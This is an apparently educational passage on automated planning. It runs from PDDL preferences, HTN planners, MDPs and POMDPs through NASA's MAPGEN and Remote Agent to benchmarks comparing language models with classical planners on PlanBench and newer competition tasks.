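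The wording of a preference affects what a planner will give up. Gerevini and Long use the example of tourists who should all see Paris. If the modeler writes this as one preference covering everybody, leaving out one tourist carries the same penalty as leaving out all of them. If the modeler writes a separate preference for each tourist, the penalty grows with each person who misses the city. PDDL3.0 does not measure how badly a plan breaks a preference, so being a minute late carries the same penalty as being a day late unless the modeler writes several preferences with different deadlines.

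Sometimes an agent can't reach every goal, or some goals cost more than they are worth. Each goal then gets a value, and the planner looks for the plan with the highest net benefit:

net benefit = total value of the goals reached − total cost of the actions

The Net Benefit Optimization track of IPC-2008 tested planners on this problem. Suppose fuel is again unlimited, two parcels at A are addressed to C, each delivery is worth 4, and every action costs 1.

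| Parcels delivered | Value | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| both | 8 | 7 | 1 |

Delivering both parcels justifies the trip, but delivering only one doesn't. A planner therefore can't decide on each goal separately, and with n goals there are 2^n sets of goals it might aim for. The planner can always do nothing, for a net benefit of zero, so it can start from that empty plan and improve on it until time runs out.

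Rewarding a plan for the goals it reaches is equivalent to penalizing it for the goals it misses. The value of the goals reached is the total value of all the goals, which is fixed, minus the value of those missed. The plan with the highest net benefit is therefore also the one with the lowest sum of action costs and missed value. In the example, these sums are 8 for no parcels, 5 + 4 = 9 for one, and 7 for both.

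### Hierarchical task networks

Costs, deadlines and preferences describe the world and what the user wants from it. People who do a job regularly also know how to go about it, and a hierarchical task network (HTN) is a way to write that knowledge down. Nau, Au and colleagues (2003), in *SHOP2*, describe one of the best-known HTN planners, which they built at the University of Maryland. Its user supplies the actions, much as in PDDL, and also a set of methods. A method breaks a large task into smaller tasks. Two methods are enough for the van:

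- To deliver a parcel, go to the parcel's town, load it, go to its destination and unload it.
- To go to a town, do nothing if the van is already there. Otherwise drive to the next town in that direction, and continue from there.

The problem then consists of a starting state and, instead of a goal, a task, "deliver the parcel to C". SHOP2 replaces this task with its four parts and begins with "go to A". The van is at B, so this becomes a drive to A. Loading is an ordinary action, so it isn't broken down further. "Go to C" becomes a drive to B and a drive to C, and unloading completes the same five-action plan as before. The planner never tries driving to C first, because neither method would produce that step. If several methods or vehicles could work, SHOP2 tries them in turn and backtracks when one fails. It plans the steps in the order the agent will carry them out, so it has the complete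 current state at each point and can do arithmetic on it.

This makes planning much faster. At the 2002 competition SHOP2 solved 899 of 904 problems, more than any of the 13 other planners. Two other planners also used hand-written advice. TLPlan solved 894 problems, and TALPlanner, which did not handle numbers, solved 610, several hundred more than the fully automatic planners. The comparison is uneven, since Nau and colleagues put much effort into writing methods for each domain, while the automatic planners had only the actions. Still, it shows how much a planner gains when an expert has already worked out how to approach the problem.

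An organisation can write its standard procedures as methods, so that the planner produces only plans that follow them. In SHOP2, whoever writes a method can also sort the options so that the planner first tries, say, the aircraft that needs the least fuel to collect a passenger. This does not guarantee an optimal plan, but Nau and colleagues found the results satisfactory even on the largest competition problems.

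A planner of this kind can find only the plans that its methods produce. If the van has a two-unit tank, A has a pump, and the two methods above are unchanged, SHOP2 sends the van to A, loads the parcel, returns to B with an empty tank and fails at the drive to C. Neither method includes refuelling, so SHOP2 reports failure although a six-action plan exists. Nau and colleagues describe SHOP2 as complete across a large set of problems, but in a narrower sense than usual, meaning that it will find a plan if the methods and actions can produce one.

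Methods can also rule out good plans while still allowing others. SHOP, the predecessor of SHOP2, had to complete one task before it started the next. With two parcels at A, it would deliver them in separate trips, which takes 11 actions. SHOP2 can interleave tasks whose order the author left open, so with the same methods it produces the seven-action plan that carries both parcels at once.

TLPlan and TALPlanner use the opposite kind of advice, rules that identify bad states for the planner to avoid. A missing rule makes the planner search more than it needs to but doesn't rule out any plans, whereas a missing HTN method may prevent it from finding some plans. Nau and colleagues considered it hard to say which kind of advice works better.

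Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2019) report in *HDDL* that many HTN planners have recently stopped relying on hand-written advice for speed and use general search techniques instead. They proposed HDDL, an extension of PDDL, as a common language so that researchers could compare these planners on the same problems. The original PDDL included a notation for hierarchies, but it never became a working standard because planners differed so much in what their methods contained.

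### MAPGEN and the Mars rovers

NASA landed two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, on Mars in January 2004. Each Martian day, the staff on the ground had 19.5 hours to study the latest data, decide what each rover should do next, and send the commands. The rovers ran on solar panels and a battery, so energy was scarce. Scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover could carry out, so that none of its capacity would go to waste. This gave the staff a planning problem with too many goals every day. A program called MAPGEN helped them solve it. Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues, who worked on MAPGEN at NASA's Ames Research Center, review its strengths and failings in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*.

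MAPGEN worked with three sets of constraints. The flight rules for operating the rover safely were the same every day and prohibited, for example, moving the robotic arm while the rover was driving. Scientists added constraints for the day, such as taking several measurements of atmospheric haze at least 30 minutes apart. The planner added more as it worked. If two activities could not overlap, it put one before the other and then treated that order as a constraint.

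Constraints of this kind are mostly limits on the time between two events, and a program can quickly work out their combined effects. Suppose three haze measurements must start between 10:00 and 12:00, at least 30 minutes apart. The first can start between 10:00 and 11:00, the second between 10:30 and 11:30, and the third between 11:00 and 12:00. If someone moves the first to 10:45, the second must start between 11:15 and 11:30 and the third between 11:45 and 12:00. If any range becomes empty, the constraints contradict each other. MAPGEN maintained these ranges for the plan it displayed. When an operator dragged an activity along the timeline, the program kept it within its range and shifted other activities as little as possible to make room.

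MAPGEN's designers decided early against a system that takes the goals and returns a finished plan. The Tactical Activity Planner, the person in charge of the day's plan, had to defend it at an approval meeting of scientists and engineers, and early tests showed that a plan built entirely by the program was too hard to analyse in the time available. MAPGEN therefore offered several degrees of automation. An operator could ask it to plan everything, to fit a chosen set of observations into the existing plan, or to place one activity as near as possible to a chosen time. To answer quickly, it gave up completeness and left out any activity that took more effort to fit in than its priority justified.

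Bresina and colleagues found that the fully automatic option produced plans with nearly as many observations as possible, which was the measure it was built for. Operators rarely used it, because the plans had no structure they could explain at the meeting. They preferred to add a few observations at a time, which gave similar results and left them with a complete plan at almost any moment. These findings come from experience with the mission, and Bresina and colleagues give no figures for the time MAPGEN saved or the science it added compared with planning by hand.

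The team most wanted to improve MAPGEN's explanations. When MAPGEN could not fit an activity into a plan, it could list a set of constraints that contradicted each other, but the list could run to hundreds of entries, and only its developers used it while building plans. The team later found that grouping related entries could typically shorten such lists about tenfold.

### Constraints that nobody wrote down

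Operators had another reason to avoid MAPGEN's fully automatic plans. The program satisfied every flight rule but produced plans that experienced staff would not have chosen, because the plans often did poorly on qualities that nobody had encoded. Scientists could require three images at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, but they could not ask for the widest possible spacing. They could restrict a reading to between 10:00 and 15:00, but they could not ask for it to be close to noon. Other qualities were harder to formalise, such as a sensible pattern of energy use over the day or how difficult the plan would be to turn into commands.

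The same limit applies to every planner, because a planner works only from the description it is given. Fox and Long point out that nobody can ask for the shortest distance in their fuel example, since no action in it records distance. They also describe a case where the metric rewards fuel in the tank, refuelling is free, and the description gives no tank capacity. No best plan exists in that case, because the planner can always improve its score by adding refuelling stops that do nothing for the delivery. In the loading example, the crane must hold the cargo when loading begins and ends, but no condition requires it to keep hold in between. Fox and Long left this condition out on purpose, so that the crane could do other work in the meantime, but the planner would produce the same plans if they had left it out by mistake.

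Neither a planner nor a program that checks its plans against the same description can detect such gaps. At the 2000 competition, the team behind SHOP made mistakes in two of its hand-written domain descriptions. SHOP's plans were valid under those descriptions but not under the official ones, so the judges disqualified it from both domains. They could catch the errors only because they had a second description to compare with. The team later wrote a program to translate the official PDDL actions for SHOP2, so that the hand-written methods at least started from a correct account of what each action does.

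## Planning under uncertainty and replanning during execution

A plan can fail even when every action is described correctly, because the parcel may slip during loading or a road may be closed. A classical plan is a fixed sequence of actions, so it doesn't cover what to do when a step turns out differently than expected. The driver needs to know what to do in whatever state the van ends up in.

### Markov decision processes

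The standard model for such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It keeps the states and actions of classical planning and adds three things:

- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. A cost counts as a negative reward.
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0.9, a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay.

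"Markov" means the probabilities of an action's outcomes depend only on the current state and the action, not on how the agent reached that state. The agent can't choose the outcome, but it sees which state it has reached before it acts again.

The solution to an MDP is a policy, which assigns an action to every state, whereas a plan lists actions in a fixed order. For example, a policy specifies what the driver does whenever the van is at A and the parcel is still on the ground, no matter how many attempts at loading have failed.

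The best policy follows from the Bellman equation, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

V(s), the value of state s, is the highest total reward that the agent can expect from s onwards. Σ sums the values of every state s′ that the action might lead to, each weighted by its probability. The bracket is therefore the immediate reward plus the average value of the next state, and "max" selects the action with the highest total. An agent that takes that action in every state follows an optimal policy.

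Suppose that delivering the parcel is worth 10, every action costs 1, γ is 1, and loading fails one time in five, leaving the parcel on the ground. The state after delivery has value 0, because nothing more happens. The other values follow by working backwards:

| State | Best action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| van at C, parcel in van | unload | 9 |
| van at B, parcel in van | drive to C | 8 |
| van at A, parcel in van | drive to B | 7 |
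| van at A, parcel at A | load | 5.75 |
| van at B, parcel at A | drive to A | 4.75 |

Only the fourth row requires algebra, because a failed attempt leaves the van in the same state. Its value satisfies V = −1 + 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × V, so V = 5.75. The van needs 5.25 actions on average, compared with five in the classical plan.

In larger problems, many states depend on one another, so a planner can't simply work backwards. Value iteration, the simplest general method, starts with a guess for the value of every state, puts the guesses into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeats with the results. If the guess for the loading state starts at 0 and the other values are already correct, it moves to 4.6, 5.52, 5.704 and so on, approaching 5.75. The method needs a table with an entry for each state. The van problem has only 12 states, but a problem with ten towns and ten parcels has 260 billion,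 and programs that keep such a table tend to run out of memory on large competition problems.

### Acting without seeing the state

In an MDP the agent always sees the current state. But a real driver may not know whether a road is open, and a penetration tester sees only the parts of a network that the test has reached. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers such cases by adding a set of observations and the probability O(o | s′, a) of observing o after action a has led to state s′. The model comes from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied it to AI.

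The agent keeps a belief state b, which gives a probability to each state it might be in. After taking action a and observing o, it computes a new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × b(s) ÷ P(o)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to state s′. Multiplying by O(o | s′, a) adjusts that probability for the observation, and dividing by P(o), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

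Suppose that the road from B to C is blocked with probability 0.3. The driver can radio a dispatcher, who reports "blocked" in 90% of cases when the road is blocked and in 20% of cases when it is open. Calling does not change the road, so the prediction step leaves the belief as it was. If the dispatcher reports "blocked", the update is:

| | Road blocked | Road open |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the call | 0.3 | 0.7 |
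| Probability of the report "blocked" | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Product of the two | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| Belief afterwards (product ÷ 0.41) | 0.66 | 0.34 |

If the dispatcher reports "blocked", there is still a one-in-three chance that the road is open, because open roads are common enough to produce many false alarms. If the dispatcher reports "open", the probability of a blockage falls to 0.03 ÷ 0.59, or about 0.05.

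The call can be worth paying for even though it moves neither the van nor the parcel. Suppose the van is at A with the parcel on board, each drive between neighbouring towns costs 1, and the toll road from A straight to C now costs 3. Going through B costs 2 if the road is open. If the road is blocked, the driver finds out at B, returns to A and takes the toll road, for a total of 5. Without a call, the route through B costs 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 2.9 on average, slightly less than the toll road.

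If the driver calls and the report is "blocked", the driver takes the toll road, which costs 3, because going through B would cost 3.98 on average. If the report is "open", the driver goes through B, at an average cost of 2.15. The reports have probabilities 0.41 and 0.59, so the average cost, excluding the call itself, is 0.41 × 3 + 0.59 × 2.15, or about 2.5. The call is therefore worth making if it costs less than 0.4.

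Information has value here only because it can change the decision. If the toll were 10, a single call would be worthless, because even after a report of "blocked" the driver would go through B, at an average cost of 8.6. A second, independent report of "blocked" would raise the probability that B is blocked to 0.90 and the average cost through B to 11, so the driver would take the toll road. Two calls can therefore be worth making when one is not, and a planner that looks only one call ahead will miss this.

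Researchers often illustrate the value of gathering information with the tiger problem, in which an agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a large reward. Listening carries a small penalty, and the agent hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. Sutton and Barto's course slides, *Partial Observability*, describe a shortcut called QMDP, which assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next step, whatever the agent does. An agent using QMDP therefore gives no value to information itself, and would wait rather than listen if waiting carried no penalty. Sutton and Barto add that the method can still work surprisingly well.

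Only small POMDPs can be solved exactly. A belief about one road is a single number, but a belief about n states takes n − 1 numbers, each with infinitely many possible values, so no table can hold an entry for every belief. Exact algorithms instead compare conditional plans, which specify an action for every sequence of observations. The tiger problem has three actions (open the left door, open the right door, listen) and two observations. A two-step plan consists of a first action and a second action for each observation, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 two-step plans. The number rises to 2,187 for three steps, 14 million for four and about 6 × 10^14 for five.

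The algorithms discard plans that are not the best for any belief, which helps a good deal, but in the worst case they discard too few. In *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994) found the existing algorithms "highly computationally inefficient" and offered a faster one. Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that the general problem is undecidable without a limit on the number of steps. Practical solvers find approximate solutions. For example, the method in *Point-based approximations for fast POMDP solving* works out good actions for a sample of beliefs and uses them for nearby beliefs too.

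### Branches and simulated trials

Planning only from the current belief takes less computation than covering every belief. A contingent plan has branches, such as "call the dispatcher; if the report is 'blocked', take the toll road, otherwise go through B". The branches form a tree, and each observation with two possible results can double its size, so twenty in a row can produce about a million branches. A planner can avoid branches by looking for a conformant plan, which works whatever the true state is. Taking the toll road is an example. Like most conformant plans, it can be wasteful, because the van pays the toll even when the other road is open. Some planners add branches only for the most dangerous failures and deal with the rest if they happen.

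Monte Carlo tree search replaces the full calculation with simulated trials. Starting from the current state, the program follows the most promising actions it has found so far, draws each outcome at random according to its probability, and adds one new state to its tree. It continues from there with a simple rule, such as random choice, until the trial ends, then updates the average result of every action taken in the trial. When time runs out, the program takes the best first action, observes what happens and starts again.

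The difficult part is dividing trials between actions that look good and actions that have hardly had a chance. A common rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári proposed in 2006, picks the action with the lowest

average cost − c × √(ln N ÷ n)

where N is the number of trials so far, n is the number that used this action, and c is a constant that the designer chooses. Suppose that ten trials have left A, eight of them through B at an average cost of 2.75 and two by the toll road at a cost of 3. With c = 1 the scores are 2.21 for B and 1.93 for the toll road. The next trial therefore takes the toll road, despite its higher average, because two trials are little evidence. As n grows the second term shrinks, and the averages decide.

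The program needs only a simulator, and it spends no time on states that its trials never reach. The method also works for POMDPs if each trial starts from a state drawn from the current belief and the tree branches on observations. If the tree branched on the true state, the simulated driver would know whether the road was open without calling. But the trials can easily miss rare disasters. If an action is fatal one time in a thousand, a hundred trials of it will include no fatal result about 90% of the time.

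### Planning as if nothing could go wrong

The alternative that needs the least computation ignores the probabilities. Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) describe FF-Replan, which turns the uncertain problem into a classical one, gives it to the FF planner, and follows the resulting plan until it observes a state that the plan did not predict. It then plans again from that state. FF-Replan won the first International Probabilistic Planning Competition in 2004, against entries that mostly solved MDPs. Yoon, Fern and Givan called it a baseline and hoped that another planner would soon beat it.

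In that competition, planners sent actions to a server, which simulated the world and returned each resulting state. Each planner had 15 minutes to attempt a problem 30 times, and the share of attempts that reached the goal counted towards its score. FF-Replan did very well on stacking blocks and delivering boxes, where a failed action does little harm. The van's unreliable loading is a problem of this kind. FF-Replan plans as if loading always works, and when the parcel slips, it makes a new plan that starts by loading again. The optimal policy does the same, so FF-Replan performs just as well here despite ignoring the probability.

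Yoon and colleagues tried two ways to make the problem classical. The version that won keeps only the most probable outcome of each action, so it can fail when the useful outcome is a less probable one. If loading worked only 40% of the time, the program would treat it as always failing and find no plan, though loading would take only two or three attempts on average. The winning version failed every attempt at a 2004 travel problem. The second version turns every possible outcome into a separate action, as though the agent could choose the outcome, and it solved that problem every time.

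The second version was also faster on some large block-stacking problems, even though it gave FF more actions to consider. An attempt to pick up a block can end with the block dropped on the table, and Yoon and colleagues suspect that FF used these drops as shortcuts.

### When replanning does badly

Replanning assumes that the agent will still have a good option after something goes wrong. Thiébaux and Little, in *Climber*, give a minimal case where it won't. A person is stuck on a roof because the ladder has fallen. Calling for help is certain to get the ladder back up, and climbing down it is then safe. Climbing down without it is fatal with probability 0.4. (The accompanying story puts the risk at 50-50, but a planner uses only the formal description.)

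The climber can call for the ladder and then use it, which takes two actions, or climb down alone, which takes one. Both versions of FF-Replan would therefore have the climber climb down alone. The first ignores the possible fall because survival is more probable, and the second plans as if it could choose the outcome in which the climber survives. If the climber falls, replanning from the new state fails because a dead end can't be undone.

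*Probabilistic planning vs replanning* (Little and Thiébaux, 2007) sets out the conditions for such failures. A 2018 blog post, *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, summarises these conditions and includes a repair that works for the climber.

A planner can account for uncertainty by giving each outcome a cost of −ln p, where p is its probability. Suppose climbing alone works 60% of the time, while calling for help and using a ladder always work. Climbing alone then costs 0.51 and the other two steps cost nothing, so the planner chooses the ladder. Adding these costs is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the lowest-cost plan is the one most likely to go exactly as written. But the costs ignore how serious each failure is. The planner would choose a step that kills one time in ten, at a cost of 0.11, over a step that works half the time and fails harmlessly, at a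 cost of 0.69.

According to *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, replanning does poorly on a problem when the agent has several routes to the goal, its choices affect which one it ends up on, and it can make a dead end less likely by choosing differently. The last condition excludes cases where the safe choice is obvious because the alternative can't lead to the goal.

On three 2004 problems with dead ends, both versions of FF-Replan failed most attempts, though on one of them, with blocks that can explode, the second version was the only planner to succeed at all. Yoon and colleagues also ran that version on the nine domains of the 2006 competition, where it beat the official winner overall and did best in five. Three of those five had dead ends, but the researchers found that the exploding blocks problems of 2006 were much easier than those of 2004. In a driving domain with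 flat tyres, many problems needed no careful choice of route, and in others the planner seemed to have been lucky. Later competitions moved towards problems on which replanning does badly, and some entrants adopted Monte Carlo tree search.

Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux's *Probabilistic Temporal Planning* lists dead ends, safety, lost opportunities and the processing power required among the weaknesses of replanning on a planetary rover. The van example illustrates a lost opportunity. A replanner that assumes the road is open, the likelier state, never calls the dispatcher, because under that assumption the call would add no information. It drives to B and sometimes has to come back, at an average cost of 2.9, compared with 2.5 plus the cost of the call if it had called first.

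### Plan, act, check, replan

An agent must be able to detect when it needs to replan. It makes a plan, takes the first action, compares the resulting state with the one it expected, and then either continues or plans again. Language-model agents work in a similar loop. Replanning whenever the two states differ would produce too many new plans, because some differences don't matter. For example, an unrelated parcel arriving at B doesn't affect the delivery. A better method is to simulate the remaining actions from the observed state and check whether their preconditions will still hold and the plan will still reach the goal.

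An agent that checks further ahead in its plan can detect problems sooner. Suppose that a colleague moves the parcel from A to B while the van is still at B. An agent that tests only the next action finds nothing wrong, since the van can still drive to A, and discovers the problem on arrival. An agent that tests the whole remaining plan detects immediately that loading at A will fail, and it loads the parcel at B instead. Neither test detects when a plan still works but is no longer the best one. To find a better plan, the agent has to plan again even when nothing has gone wrong.

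### Remote Agent on Deep Space 1

NASA launched Deep Space 1 in October 1998 to try out new technologies. One of them was Remote Agent, a program that controlled parts of the spacecraft for two periods in May 1999. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues (2000), in *Remote Agent Experiment*, describe its three components:

- The planner turned goals into a timed plan.
- The Executive carried out the plan by breaking each task into commands.
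- Livingstone, the diagnosis program, compared the commands with the sensor readings and worked out the condition of each device.

The goals were brief, such as an hour of navigation work every day and at most 12 hours of thrust from the ion engine, and the planner worked out the steps needed to meet them. For navigation, the spacecraft had to turn to point its camera at asteroids and photograph them.

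Livingstone inferred the hidden state without a full table of probabilities. It used a model of how each device behaves in each condition, working or faulty, and looked for the most likely combination of conditions that fitted the sensor readings. A reading that contradicted a command could mean a broken device or a broken sensor.

Remote Agent responded to failures at two levels. The Executive first asked Livingstone for a quick repair, such as resetting a device or repeating a command. The plan allowed spare time for each task, so a quick repair left it intact. If every repair failed, the Executive dropped the rest of the plan, put the spacecraft into a safe standby state and asked the planner for a new plan that took the damage into account. Standby was necessary because the planner needed 50 to 90 minutes on the spacecraft's computer. If the problem was too serious for replanning, the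 program waited for help from Earth, according to *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

The experiment began on 17 May. The team simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. After several failed attempts to turn the camera off, Remote Agent made a new plan in which the camera stayed on and used power. The next morning, a real fault occurred when the ion engine, which Remote Agent had started, did not shut down on schedule. The Executive had stopped because two of its processes were each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The spacecraft was in no danger, and the team ended the run with about 70% of the experiment's objectives met.

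The planner could not help, because the Executive was the component that detected failures and requested new plans. The safeguard was outside Remote Agent, which the spacecraft's ordinary software or a single command from Earth could shut down.

The fault depended on unlucky timing and had not appeared in about 3,000 runs on the ground, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999). A model checker, a program that examines every order in which processes can interleave, might have caught it. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, reports that a NASA group used one on a model of part of the Executive in 1997 and found five errors. One had the same form as the later fault but was in another part of the code. A process checked that nothing had changed and then began to wait for the next change, so it missed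 any change that came between the check and the wait. The group had suggested making the two steps uninterruptible.

The team wrote a correction, but the mission's managers declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. The team instead spent the night designing a six-hour run, which Remote Agent flew on 21 May. The program reset an electronics unit to recover from a simulated failure, traced a second simulated failure to a sensor rather than the device it measured, and worked around a thruster that would not open. One message about the engine was actually lost, which left Remote Agent with a wrong estimate of the engine's state but did no harm. The experiment met all its objectives, but they were set for a 35-hour demonstration, and the team had prepared for most of the failures.

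Bernard and colleagues also report a weakness in the planner that did not appear during the flight. In the last four months before the flight, testers found many cases in which the planner worked correctly but could not find a plan in time. Some arose because earlier tests had assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, when a turn could take over an hour. Such cases were most likely in unusual situations, when an agent most needs a new plan.

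### The soldiers of F.E.A.R.

*F.E.A.R.*, a 2005 shooting game by the American studio Monolith Productions, runs the same loop much faster. *Three States and a Plan* (Orkin, 2006) explains how the game's enemy characters choose what to do. In the studio's earlier games, programmers wrote rules by hand for when a character should switch from one behaviour to another, and the rules became unmanageable. In *F.E.A.R.*, each character has a set of goals with priorities and a set of actions with preconditions, effects and costs, much as in STRIPS. It pursues the most important goal for which it can find a plan, using A\* to search for the plan with the lowest total cost.

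Orkin gives a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the enemy. The soldier fires a gun. The assassin, whose actions include lunges, clings to a wall and jumps down on the player. The rat has no way to attack, so its planner finds no plan for killing the enemy and the rat keeps patrolling.

Replanning matters because the player is unpredictable. In Orkin's example, a soldier tries to come through a door that the player is holding shut. When that fails, the soldier kicks the door. When that fails too, the soldier dives through a window and attacks at close range. After each failure, the game records the obstacle in the character's memory for the planner to use. Without that record, the planner would have the same description as before and return the same plan.

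The designers limited the computation that planning requires. The description of the world is a short list of fixed length, with room for only one weapon and one target, and separate code decides which ones to consider. Some facts, such as whether a safe escape route exists, take long to compute, so the game checks them only when an action needs them. A soldier's fatal mistake does almost no harm to the game, so the climber's problem hardly arises.

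Players credited the soldiers with more planning than they did. When a soldier's cover fails, a simple coordinating program may order the soldier to another position, and if a wall is in the way, the route may lead around to the player's side. Players took this for flanking, but Orkin explains that the game has no flanking manoeuvre and that the soldier is moving to the only valid cover it knows of.

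## Language models as planners

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It can write a plan the same way it writes anything else, though it isn't built specifically for planning. Given a description of the van's world, in English or PDDL, it produces "drive to A", then "load", then "drive to B", choosing each fragment based on all the text before it.

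The planners described so far store states and test every precondition before applying an action. A language model has no such store. To write a valid third action, it must infer from the text where the first two left the van and the parcel. Newer models, known as reasoning models, write out lengthy working before the plan. In that working they can try an action, find that it leads to a dead end and go back, which resembles search. But nothing guarantees that they follow the effects of each action correctly or consider every alternative.

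Unlike a good planner, a language model therefore guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. Its plan may include an action whose preconditions are false, and it may miss a plan that exists. If the problem has a formal description, a validator (researchers mostly use VAL) can catch an invalid plan, but it can't check a model's answer that the goal is unreachable.

However, a language model can be given a problem that nobody has formalised, and its training text already includes a lot about how people deliver parcels.

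### The claim that language models cannot plan

Early results were poor. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) poses problems from planning competitions and checks the answers with a program. Its main test is Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges stacked blocks one at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. The 600 problems have three to five blocks and need at most 16 actions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote a valid plan for 34.3% of them, and the older InstructGPT-3 for 6.8%.

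PlanBench also tests the skills that planning depends on. Given a state and a sequence of valid actions, GPT-4 worked out the resulting state correctly in 31.8% of cases. A planner does this by applying one short formula per action. Given a plan, GPT-4 correctly judged whether it was valid, and identified the fault if there was one, in 58.6% of cases.

Another version of the benchmark replaces the names of actions, facts and objects with misleading words or random strings. This makes no difference to a planner, which uses names only as labels. GPT-4 solved 4.3% of the problems with misleading names.

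Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) argued from such results that language models cannot plan by themselves, in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*. They pointed out that a model does the same amount of computation for each fragment of text however hard the question is, so it can't work out the answer to a very hard question in one word. They took the sharp drop in performance on renamed problems as a sign that models were retrieving plans that resembled their training text.

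They also had an explanation for the more favourable reports. Planning requires knowing the usual steps and fitting them together so that none undoes another. Models are good at supplying the steps, and their failure to fit them together goes unnoticed when people only want an outline, such as a "wedding plan" that nobody will carry out literally.

Models also could not improve by checking their own work. On graph colouring, a puzzle in which neighbouring points must have different colours, GPT-4 was no better at recognising correct answers than at producing them. Its results got worse when it criticised its own attempts and tried again, because it rejected correct colourings and replaced them with wrong ones.

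This argument was about models that answer at once. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, found that an early version, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the 600 Blocksworld problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier model. But it solved only 52.8% of the problems with misleading names, and 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 actions. It also cost about $42 per hundred problems, while Fast Downward solved all 600 on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each.

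*Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) reported a similar result from a wider test of nine models on 93 problems from five competition domains. The best two, o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning, solved 63.4%. Models did well at moving blocks and running a lift but struggled to plan for a robot bartender that can hold only one object at a time.

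### 360 new tasks

The earlier conclusion no longer holds for models released since August 2025. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the learning track of the 2023 planning competition, so that no model could have seen the answers in training. The tasks are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than 1,000 actions.

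Each model received the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had one attempt per task and no tools. A task counted as solved only if VAL accepted the plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and eight gibibytes of memory per task. Corrêa and colleagues then repeated the test after replacing every name with a random string.

| Planner or model | Solved, original names | Solved, random names |
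|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 |

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of the 45 tasks about making sandwiches for children with allergies, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. On the planetary rover tasks, Gemini solved only 16 and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. All three planners solved every lift task, while Gemini missed nine. The models did best where a plan repeats a simple pattern many times. In Blocksworld, for example, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks, a method that works for any number of blocks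 but can waste many moves.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that, even with random names, it often identified a domain from its structure alone, for instance by recognising a box-pushing puzzle as Sokoban. It did this regularly in four domains and never in the other four, so memories of similar problems may have helped it in the first four. They can't explain the whole result, however, because Gemini 3.1 Pro solved seven fewer tasks with random names than with the original ones in each group of domains.

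Corrêa and colleagues strongly caution that the language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than classical planners. A classical planner typically solves a task within seconds on one processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of graphics-processor memory just to run. The study also compares the models only with general planners, not with programs such as Moose, which learn a domain first.

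The other caveat is that any valid plan counted, optimal or not. Corrêa and colleagues write that classical planners still have a decisive advantage in optimal planning, but the gap has narrowed on one kind of problem. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems that involve finding certain blocks in a row of towers and stacking them in order. LAMA ran into trouble at about 25 such blocks, and A\* with the LM-cut heuristic solved no problems within its 60-second limit. Gemini found optimal plans for some problems with more than 100 such blocks.

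Each wanted block in these problems stands in a different tower, so clearing the wanted blocks and then stacking them gives a shortest plan without any search. Moving one obstructing block to the table takes two actions, and so does adding a wanted block to the new stack. With four wanted blocks, each under three others, the shortest plan therefore has 4 × 3 × 2 + 3 × 2 = 30 actions. When Bohnet and colleagues put two wanted blocks in each tower, so that the order of clearing mattered, Gemini still solved about 58% of the problems, but its valid plans were typically 25 to 35% longer than necessary. The share it solved with an optimal plan fell from 21% to 10%.

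### Planning while acting

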